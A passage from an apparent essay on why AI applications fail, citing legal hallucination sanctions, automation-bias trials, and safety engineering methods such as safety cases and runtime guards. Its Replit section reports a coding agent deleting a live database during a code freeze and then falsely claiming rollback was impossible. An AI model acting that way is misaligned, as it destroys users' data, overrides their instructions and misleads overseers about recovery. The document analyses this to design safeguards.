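Each of these sources leaves out something a builder needs. Magesh and colleagues tested real products, but only at one moment. Das and colleagues varied the model but used research systems, and Liu and colleagues followed several generations of a free chatbot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes similar criticisms of legal AI evaluations in general, which it says appear slowly while the field changes quickly, measure different tasks, and cover only particular tools at a particular time.

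A builder could settle whether better models make an application more dependable by testing one product on one task across several generations of models, keeping the documents, the search and the definition of failure unchanged. The requests should follow the product's operational profile, and reviewers should not know which model wrote which answer. The builder should then adapt the prompt to each new model and repeat the test, because a prompt written for an older model may put a newer one at a disadvantage. Comparing the two results would show how much of any regression the builder could repair by changing the prompt.

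The smaller the change an assessor needs to detect, the more citations the test requires. At the usual 5% significance level, roughly 200 independent citations from each version give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false citations from 1.23% to 6.57%. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,000 from each. Hardly anyone can afford the larger test, but a vendor can easily afford to run the smaller one before every update.

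A hospital could run the same kind of test on a note-taking tool by comparing each draft with the recording of the consultation. The hospital would need to count both omissions and additions, and grade each error by the harm it could do, because a missing drug allergy matters far more than a misspelt street name.

If errors fell with every new model in most products, that would be strong evidence that the model is the source of failure. If they fell in some products and rose in others, as they did with the two search methods, builders would have to treat each new model as a new component and test it inside their own product. A hospital might also find that its drafts improved while just as many patients came to harm, which would suggest a cause outside the model, such as the separate medication list.

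Someone has to plan for this test before the next model arrives, because nobody can ask a version new questions once its supplier has withdrawn it. A vendor that saved its product's answers to the same few hundred questions before each update would have a record that no outsider can now reconstruct.

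## Whether human and organisational checks catch the model's errors

Even a research tool that produces very few false citations produces some, and somebody has to catch them before they reach a judge. People who regard the model as the source of failure would say that the invented case causes any resulting harm, while Leveson and Dobbe would ask why nothing stopped it. Both can be right, because an accident usually requires both an error and a missed check. But the two views would lead a firm to spend its money differently, and the better choice depends on how often the checks work. Court records and public statements about three incidents from 2025 show how particular checks failed, and controlled trials measure how often people accept wrong advice.

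### A brief that three AI reviews did not fix

In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark case against his client, Affable Avenue. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, and attributed invented quotations to real cases. Judge Failla explains how this happened, as far as anyone could establish, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026).

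Feldman had given up his subscription to a legal database because of its cost. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association's library, but said he had no time. He said he found cases through Google and vLex, a research tool with some AI features. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally ran it through AI again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

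Failla accepted that AI had made up the cases, but found his suggestion that the checking programs had introduced the errors incoherent. If the three reviews did take place, they can't have achieved much. If each had independently removed half of the fake cases, the 14 that remained would imply about 112 at the start, in a brief that ended up with 60 cases in all.

The lawyer who caught the errors represented another defendant, who also wanted the case dismissed. Two days after the filing, he sent Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and 8 real ones with false quotations. When Feldman asked him to check the next draft too, he refused and told the court. Feldman's written explanation to the judge then contained another false quotation. A later brief cited one more non-existent case, although earlier briefs in the same lawsuit, including one of Feldman's, had cited the right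 one. Failla entered judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's conduct, without ruling on its arguments.

In his explanation, Feldman wrongly attributed a quotation to a court. The words came from a 2023 article about the risks of ChatGPT in legal work, on the website of Goldberg Segalla, a law firm that also had to explain a false citation that summer.

### A brief that several partners reviewed

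The law firm Goldberg Segalla represented the Chicago Housing Authority in a case about two children with brain damage from lead poisoning. After a jury awarded $24.1 million, the firm asked the judge to set the verdict aside and cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case that does not exist. According to the judge's sanctions order, *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), the partner who did the initial research, a lawyer for eleven years, used ChatGPT. She knew it could hallucinate but did not realise it could make up a case's name and publication details. She also knew other partners would review her work.

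The lawyers did review the brief, but according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a law firm's account of the order, the lead lawyer did not regard checking the cases as part of the final review. The lead lawyer's firm also had a policy on AI. Several experienced people read the brief, but apparently none of them had the job of looking up the cases. A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers read for argument and style and each assumes someone else has opened the sources.

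Klemchuk reports other errors besides the false case. The opposing lawyers found 14 places where a cited case did not support the statement attached to it, and hallucinations in two earlier filings. The judge ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who signed the motion to pay $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

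The opposing lawyers were searching their opponents' work for invented law, but they did not reliably check their own and made the same mistake. *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, an article by another law firm, HeplerBroom, reports that their request for sanctions quoted the Illinois Supreme Court on candour. The quotation came from ChatGPT and does not appear in the court's opinion.

### A coding agent that deleted live data

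Replit sells a coding agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, during a 12-day trial by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, the agent deleted his production database, which holds an application's live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Nothing in the software blocked the deletion, so the freeze evidently depended on the agent following that instruction.

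The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier copy was impossible. His posts, reproduced by LatestLY, show that he later found the rollback did work. The Stack, a technology news site, considered the affair overblown and attributed much of it to Lemkin's acceptance of the agent's claim. Lemkin got his data back, but a user who had believed the agent for longer might have started rebuilding the database from scratch.

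Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without giving it access to live code. NDTV reports that he also promised an investigation. The public evidence cited here comes from the two men's posts and the agent's own messages, so it is much weaker than a court's findings.

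### Changes that would have prevented the accidents

The table assigns the faults in each incident to the model, the software around it, the user and the organisation. The last row gives one change that would probably have been enough.

| | Flycatcher | Jordan v. CHA | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Invented cases and quotations | Invented a case | Deleted live data and gave false advice about recovery |
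| Integration | Checking tools left 14 fake cases in the brief | No check between ChatGPT's output and the draft | Agent had write access to live data during a freeze |
| User | Feldman did not read the cases | Drafter trusted the citation | Lemkin at first believed that rollback was impossible |
| Organisation | No colleague is known to have checked the brief | Reviewing partners did not look up the cases | Replit had not separated live data from test data |
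| Sufficient change | Look up every case before filing | Give one named person the job of reading every cited case | Deny the agent write access to live data |

The three changes, all outside the model, would have prevented the accidents, but so would a model that never invented cases or deleted live data. When an accident needs two faults, removing either one prevents it, so asking what would have prevented it cannot show which fault was the real cause. The three changes therefore support Leveson's view less than they seem to.

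It is more useful to compare changes by how many errors each covers and who can make it. Replit could deny its agent write access to live data without waiting for a better model, and this would stop any deletion, whatever the model's reason for attempting it. Looking up case names would have caught *Mack v. Anderson*, but not the 14 misused citations. To catch those, a person has to read each case and compare it with the brief. Software can enforce a permission or flag a case it can't find, but catching errors of meaning still depends heavily on a reader's attention.

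### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains in a summary of the research that this bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Most of the recent trials concern doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

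| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a working product, and nearly a third of the last 40 were wrong. A radiologist might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong that often.

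Training in AI does not remove the effect either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. The researchers randomly assigned 44 of them to two groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unaltered advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

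*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same kind of advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other cases. Nobody had to use the advice, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants did.

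Every physician in this trial had taken the course and had access to the advice, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped or whether flawed advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced their accuracy well below what it was without advice.

### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

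Builders often add links to sources so that users can check an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a retrieval assistant for dermatology and gave 46 physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

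With the assistant's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

In 48 of the decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where none of the sources seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and causation may partly run the other way, because a physician who already finds an answer convincing may read its source more generously. Still, the result matters for designs that display a supporting passage beside each statement, as the constraints for the hospital's note-taking tool required. A passage that is on the right topic but does not establish the point could make a wrong statement harder to catch.

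### Interface designs that helped

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, using a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

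The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, but the other two groups showed no clear gain. The list was the riskiest format, because when GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, 80.0% of the diagnoses from radiologists who saw the list matched it. These radiologists may have stopped considering diagnoses outside the five listed.

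However, step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists reject errors any better than a bare diagnosis did. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, 30.4% of radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's with the reasoning and 30.6% without it. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

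A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes another trial by the team that ran the one in Pakistan, this time with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red-to-green traffic light. The rating was an average from three models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

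That is encouraging evidence for a simple change, though the interval is also consistent with a very small benefit. The score combines cases with good and bad advice, so it does not show how many of the planted errors the physicians rejected. The three models behind the signal can also share the main model's mistakes, and a green light beside an error that all of them missed might be worse than no light.

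Another design requires people to decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The physicians in the dermatology study all committed to an answer first, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that were followed by wrong advice. Deciding first may also make advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came early but hardly did so once physicians had formed a hypothesis.

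The same summary of the research suggests a reason for these mixed results: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but a radiologist has to repeat most of a diagnosis to check it, and fluent reasoning does not shorten that work much.

### What incident records leave out

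Researchers running trials can count the errors that people catch, because they planted the errors or know the right answers. Incident records generally don't show how many errors were caught. For example, a register would list 100 briefs with fake cases whether lawyers had drafted 200 such briefs and caught half, or drafted 10,000 and caught 99%. It therefore can't show whether human review is poor or excellent.

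Whether anyone finds an error after filing is also partly a matter of chance. The opposing lawyers in Chicago found most of the misused citations only because *Mack v. Anderson* had made them suspicious. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, reports that they had five days and could go through only part of the file. Many briefs never get such a check. Fake cases are over-represented in the records because an opponent can discover one with a single search, while finding a subtly wrong summary of a real case takes careful reading.

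Hindsight is a problem here too, though this criticism is fairly weak for the changes in the table. Looking up *Mack v. Anderson* seems obvious now, but the firm had to decide beforehand how to divide its time among every fact, date and argument in the motion. However, a federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, so Feldman could have known beforehand that he should read the case.

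Those who compile the records also do so for their own purposes. Failla had to decide whether Feldman had broken a rule that applies to lawyers, so her opinion contains far more about him than about the software. She could decide without knowing which program invented the cases, much as the tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada could. Registers add further interpretation. The OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) relies on press reports, and its explanation describes the event as misuse, a failure to verify and a malfunction, without choosing between them.

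An agent's own account of its error is even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent, explaining a deletion, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. An investigator would need the log of commands, the permissions and the full text the model received.

### The defence of human review

People found the problem in all three incidents. The lawyer for the other defendant needed two days, the opposing lawyers in Chicago needed less than a week for part of a file, and Lemkin discovered for himself that the rollback worked. In the law cases, nobody compared the text with a source during the reviews that failed. The incidents are arguably evidence against careless review, but they are little evidence against review by someone who has time, a separate source of evidence and a reason to look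 for mistakes.

Trials may also understate how well people catch errors at work. In the trials with planted errors, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong, and participants were diagnosing patients they did not know from written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics. To test whether the chatbot had changed what doctors wrote in their notes, the researchers used a classifier, which could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They take this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the result would look much the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and it does not measure how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed.

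People who appear to defer to a model's error would sometimes have made the same error without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a specialised model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the diagnosis was also wrong without the model. Only the other 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong with the model's advice.

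Twelve harmful changes in more than 5,000 observations is a good result, but the pathologists had so few mainly because the model was wrong only 2.3% of the time. Since 81 of the 120 diagnoses were wrong anyway, at most 39 could have been right without the model, and wrong advice overturned 12 of those, or at least 31%. In the same situation, the physicians in the dermatology study gave up 35% of their right answers.

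Human review can also remove correct answers. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors who used a model did not reliably outperform the model alone. Hospitals still have reason to keep the doctor, who can examine the patient and notice when the description of the case is wrong. Tests on written cases cannot measure this. The value of review is the harm it prevents by stopping errors, minus the harm it causes by spoiling correct answers and the time it takes.

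### Measuring the value of review

A hospital could measure how well clinicians catch its note-taking tool's errors by having experts compare a sample of the drafts and signed notes with the recordings. This would show how many errors clinicians corrected, how many they missed and how often they introduced new ones. Most products already produce the drafts, so the main expense would be the experts' time.

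Measuring how many errors clinicians catch takes a lot of expert time when errors are rare. Estimating the share they catch to within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 errors. If 1 draft in 100 has a serious error, experts would have to review about 10,000 drafts to find that many, which would take over 800 hours at five minutes per draft.

Planting errors is much quicker, because the hospital knows where they are. It could add one to every 200th draft, and software would remove it after the clinician signed and before the note reached the patient's record. A hospital that writes 500 notes a day would have its 100 errors in 40 working days. The rate has to stay low, because clinicians who expect frequent planted errors will check more carefully than usual. The hospital should tell clinicians about the audit in advance. Planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones,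 such as "no known allergies" in a consultation where nobody mentioned allergies.

The hospital could test whether better checks or a better model would help more by randomly assigning clinics to the old model or a new one, and to ordinary review or a required comparison with the recording. It would then count the serious errors left in the signed notes. If the new model reduced these errors under both kinds of review, and the extra checking made little difference, the hospital should spend its money on the model. If errors fell only where clinicians had to check the recording, it would do better to lengthen appointments so that they have time to do so.

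## Whether safety engineering methods work on general models

After a hospital has measured how well its note-taking tool and its clinicians' checks work, someone must still decide whether the results justify using the tool with patients. Safety engineers make such decisions about aircraft and nuclear plants by listing hazards, setting a limit for each and collecting evidence that the design stays within those limits. They developed these methods for systems with a fixed purpose. A specialised application has a fixed purpose too, but the general model it is built on does not, and engineers disagree about how much that matters.

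### Methods for parts that wear out

Some AI researchers have borrowed failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that examines a system part by part. Khlaaf objects that hardware engineers designed FMEA for random failures, whose rates they can measure, whereas a general model's failures are systematic. Like Leveson, Khlaaf warns that examining parts one at a time can miss harm caused by their interactions.

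This objection is stronger against the method's likelihood scores than against its questions about how a step might go wrong. An analyst can ask those questions without knowing how often the step will fail, and Rismani and colleagues found real hazards in image generators by asking them.

Methods that calculate a probability for the whole system have a similar problem. An engineer can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that each new release or round of fine-tuning can change its behaviour. They propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. Their argument applies to the inside of the model, so a builder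 can still treat the whole model as one part and measure how often it fails at one job.

Software engineers dealt with systematic failures long before language models existed. They use more rigorous methods to build programs that could do more harm, including mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. Khlaaf explains that this approach assumes engineers determine what a program does by how they write it. The developers of a model design its learning process but not what it learns, so they could follow every recommended practice and still not know how the model will interpret a refund policy.

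The older methods remain useful for the ordinary code around a model. Khlaaf cites a self-driving system in which a calculation produced an invalid number and caused uncontrolled acceleration. Standard software checks can find that kind of fault.

### Components without a context

A supplier that tried to prove a general model safe once, for every product, would be doing something similar to what car makers have tried with components. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 recognises a "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse separately from any particular vehicle. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, report that this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in some combination. Analysing all the possible layouts was more complicated than analysing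 one actual vehicle.

That motor involved no AI and had only a handful of layouts. A general model could be part of a billing assistant, a sepsis alert or a coding agent, and a wrong number would cause different harm in each.

Dobbe uses what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility" to explain the problem. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such limit, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole system. When something goes wrong, a company under commercial pressure tends to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. He adds that buying the model from elsewhere separates the people who develop it from those who know the work it will do.

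He therefore recommends simpler models or no AI for many safety-critical uses. This is good advice where a simpler model can do the job. If the phone company only needs to send messages to the right department, it can train a small classifier with twelve possible outputs and test each one thoroughly, but that classifier could not explain a bill.

Dobbe's claim that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron rules out certifying a model for everything, but not building a safe billing assistant.

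### Defining where an application may operate

Khlaaf accepts most of these criticisms and proposes writing down the missing context. Engineers of automated cars already define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Aviation authorities similarly approve particular aircraft designs and have no test for vehicles in general. By this reasoning, an assessor can approve one use of a general model without evaluating the model for every possible task.

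Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and money. The assessor works through combinations of these and records the hazards. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of non-white skin might miss a patient's cancer. The assessor rates this hazard for severity and frequency, proposes a remedy, and then rates the hazard again.

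These categories are better for finding hazards than for deciding when software should stop. They don't include conditions for handing a conversation over to a person, which a support assistant needs. A domain for the phone company's assistant might look like this.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Household customers who have logged in | Business customers, or anyone asking about another person's account |
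| Inputs | Typed questions in English about bills and refunds | Attachments, other languages, legal disputes |
| Actions | Explain a bill, quote the policy, pay a refund of up to $50 | Pay a larger refund, change a contract |
| Conditions | Policy file checked that day, model version that passed the tests | Policy database down, new model version |

The assistant would hand over to an employee whenever a request fell outside the domain. It would also hand over if the customer asked for a person, reported a death or said they could not pay, or if the account record contradicted what the customer said. If no employee was available, it would take a message without promising anything.

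Ordinary software can enforce some of these boundaries, such as the login, the $50 limit and the model version. Others depend on the meaning of the text. For example, no instrument can measure whether a complaint about a bill has become a legal dispute, so another model may have to classify the complaint, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Those mistakes can matter more than mistakes inside the domain. Suppose 5% of requests fall outside the domain, and the assistant wrongly accepts a tenth of these and mishandles a fifth of those it accepts. Then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000, of all requests go wrong. If the company's limit is 1 failure in 1,000, the assistant has reached it even if it never makes a mistake inside the domain.

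A written domain also makes older methods easier to apply. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts use guide words to imagine how a system could depart from what it should do. For a reply about refunds, "omission" might lead them to consider a reply that leaves out an exclusion, and "other than" a reply that quotes the rule for business customers. McDermid and colleagues want to connect these guide words to known weaknesses of general models, such as poor performance on data unlike their training data. They call the idea speculative, because the method works for conventional systems partly because of their tight scope. If so, it should work better on a billing assistant than on a general chatbot.

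Defining the domain where an assistant will be used doesn't show that it is safe there. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work, so a company still needs evidence and a way to connect that evidence to the harm it wants to prevent.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set the goals, and the companies that build and run a system must argue that they have met those goals.

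Habli and colleagues propose a structure for AI that is "balanced, integrated and grounded", hence BIG. It has four linked arguments:

- The ethics argument concerns who benefits, who bears the remaining risk and whether that is fair.
- The system argument covers hazards and controls in the actual setting, including what happens when the system leaves its operating domain.
- The purpose-specific model argument shows that the model meets the safety requirements for its job.
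- The general-purpose model argument concerns dangerous capabilities that would matter in any product, such as helping someone to make weapons.

Each requirement on the model has to come from a hazard in the setting where it is used. In one example, a satellite uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The main hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control this hazard, the system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite images. False alarms are a separate hazard because they send firefighters to the wrong place, so the system must not produce more than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Engineers then turn these figures into targets for the network.

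The phone company could do the same with wrong refund deadlines. It might decide that at most 1 in 10,000 refund conversations may end with the customer believing a wrong deadline. If a filter catches 90% of wrong deadlines, the model may give a wrong deadline in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations. That limit depends on a claim about the filter, so the company has to test the filter on mistakes this model makes. If the filter catches only half of those, the model's limit drops to 1 in 5,000. Habli and colleagues place the safety case for retrieval in the purpose-specific argument, so the evidence there would cover the model together with its documents.

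A builder who rents a model would find parts of this structure hard to complete. In another example, a model trained to recommend treatment for sepsis proposed a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, while clinicians made such a change in 3%. The researchers retrained the model with adjusted inputs and a penalty for sudden dose changes, and the figure fell to 8%. The builder of a typical application can't retrain the supplier's model like this. The builder also can't justify the choice of training data, which is central to the purpose-specific argument, without knowing what the data were.

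A safety argument for a general model does not show that an application built on it is dependable. For example, evidence that a model won't help make a bioweapon is almost useless for judging how well it reads refund policies. The application's builder has to rely mainly on tests of the finished application, which lose much of their value when the supplier updates the model.

There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive proof that they work. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft criticised safety cases that had become a paperwork exercise. A phone company could likewise produce a polished safety case diagram in which every claim relied on a weak test.

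Published examples for products built on language models would help settle how serious these problems are. The safety cases that Habli and colleagues credit to Anthropic concern the risks of its models. Habli and colleagues' own examples include a robot that helps people dress, but only one involves a language model. That example is a pre-release evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not of a product built on it. They call for case studies of actual AI systems in many fields.

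### Guards around an untrusted model

Another approach is to assume that the model will fail and prevent its failures from doing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that nobody understands these models well enough to justify high confidence in them. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs and step in when a check fails. Engineers have long used similar designs for ready-made software of uncertain quality.

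Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft flown by an AI. If the aircraft is safe anywhere inside a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the safety argument hardly depends on the AI.

The arithmetic for a refund guard is similar:

rate of bad refunds = (rate at which the model proposes them) × (share of them the guard misses)

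If the guard misses at most 1 bad refund in 10,000, at most 1 request in 10,000 can end in a bad refund, even if the model proposes one every time. The company has to establish the guard's miss rate, but it can do so by inspecting and testing ordinary code.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. Conventional software can calculate whether changing lanes would cause a collision, but it needs the positions of the other cars, which usually come from AI. If the AI misses a pedestrian, the guard will allow a dangerous manoeuvre. Simple emergency braking partly avoids this problem but covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

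A conventional guard is feasible if someone can state the limit exactly, ordinary software can obtain the facts needed to check it, and there is something safe to do when the check fails. Only some outputs of specialised applications meet these conditions.

| Output | Check | Can conventional software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| A refund payment | Compare the amount and date with the account and the policy | Yes, and an employee can take over if they conflict |
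| A command to a live database | Deny the agent permission to write | Yes |
| A new drug dose | Compare it with the previous dose | Yes, if both are recorded as numbers |
| A case citation | Find the case and decide whether it supports the argument | It can find the case, but not judge the argument |
| "No known allergies" in a clinical note | Compare the note with what the patient said | No, because it has to understand the conversation |

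Designers also need to consider what the system should do when a check fails. Clinicians sometimes had reason to change a dose by a large amount, so a guard that blocked every large change would itself cause harm. Asking a doctor to confirm each large change would be safer, provided the doctor had time to think about it.

Builders can sometimes redesign a product to make a guard feasible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so it no longer needs to recognise other traffic. The phone company could let the model choose which policy clause applies and have ordinary software insert the deadline from an up-to-date table. The model might still choose the wrong clause, but it could no longer invent a deadline.

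Many applications have little around the model to check its output. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that a product that is little more than a wrapper around a language model cannot be dependable without external checks, and that the checker will probably need AI too. McDermid and colleagues warn that if the product and its checker use the same underlying model, they may share its limitations, even if builders fine-tune the checker separately or give it different documents.

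Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion is too strong for low-stakes products. They are concerned with failure rates of around one in a million, and accept that testing can be enough for everyday risks. Supporting a claim of one in a million by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure, but a phone company can run the 3,000 needed to support a claim of one in 1,000. It could therefore rely on testing for explanations of bills and put a guard on payments. Testing alone could not realistically give a hospital the confidence it would want in a drug dose, so the case for a guard is much stronger there.

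### Standards in 2026

Functional-safety standards cover the functions that keep equipment safe, such as one that stops a machine when somebody opens its gate. The main international document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. The second is similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's guard. The certification company Nemko explains that TR 5469, as a technical report, offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements.

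Its planned successor, TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes the requirements as being for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The comment period for a draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

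According to ISO/IEC, the planned text applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, so its scope does not exclude language models. It gives particular detail on machine learning. However, a builder may not be able to meet the requirements with a rented model whose training data and weights are secret.

Car makers have a separate document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800), first published in December 2024. Neither it nor the general series is an obvious fit for a legal research tool, since a false citation doesn't make a machine dangerous. The tool's builder can borrow the methods, but will probably get little help from a standard in deciding which failure rates are acceptable.

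### A convincing demonstration

The best way to test these methods would be to publish a complete safety case for one ordinary product and then see whether its predictions came true. The phone company's refund assistant would do. The case would need:

- the written domain, with measurements of how often requests fall outside it and how often the assistant notices
- a limit for each hazard, and the name of the person who accepted it
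- test results for the exact versions of the model, prompt, documents and filters in use
- trials of the guard with bad refunds, including ones that the model itself had proposed
- evidence that employees respond to handovers in time and have the information they need
- a list of changes that would make the case invalid until someone repeated the tests

A separate team should try to refute the developers' safety case. McDermid and colleagues suggest that testers present an opposing "risk case", so that a regulator can compare the two. The testers might find, for example, that customers can get a second refund by starting a new conversation.

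The company should also choose warning signs that would appear before serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, something is wrong with the car or with the argument for its safety, even if nobody has been hurt. The phone company could count how often the guard blocks a refund. A sudden rise after a model update would mean that the model had become worse at handling refunds or that customers were asking for different things.

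Suppose the case predicts at most 1 wrong refund payment in 10,000 requests, and the desk handles 1,000 requests a day. That allows about 36 wrong payments a year. If auditors found 110, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The year should include at least one update from the model's supplier, because the test would be unusually easy if the model didn't change.

The auditors should also check whether each serious failure came from a hazard on the company's list. If nearly all did, and they were no more frequent than predicted, the methods would have worked on a product built on a general model. If most came from hazards that neither team had imagined, Dobbe's advice to use something simpler would look much more convincing, even if the total number of failures was low.

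## Whether these failures belong to AI safety

A safety case for a refund assistant would clearly be safety engineering. Researchers disagree about whether it would also be AI safety, a field with its own conferences, funders and advisers to governments. Some would use the term only for preventing disasters that future systems might cause, which would exclude wrong refunds.

Choosing a definition of AI safety would settle part of this disagreement. The rest is a factual disagreement about whether false citations and deleted databases have the same causes as severe failures. If they do, research on them could help prevent a catastrophe. If not, a funder who cares only about catastrophe should spend the money elsewhere.

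### Three conceptions of the field

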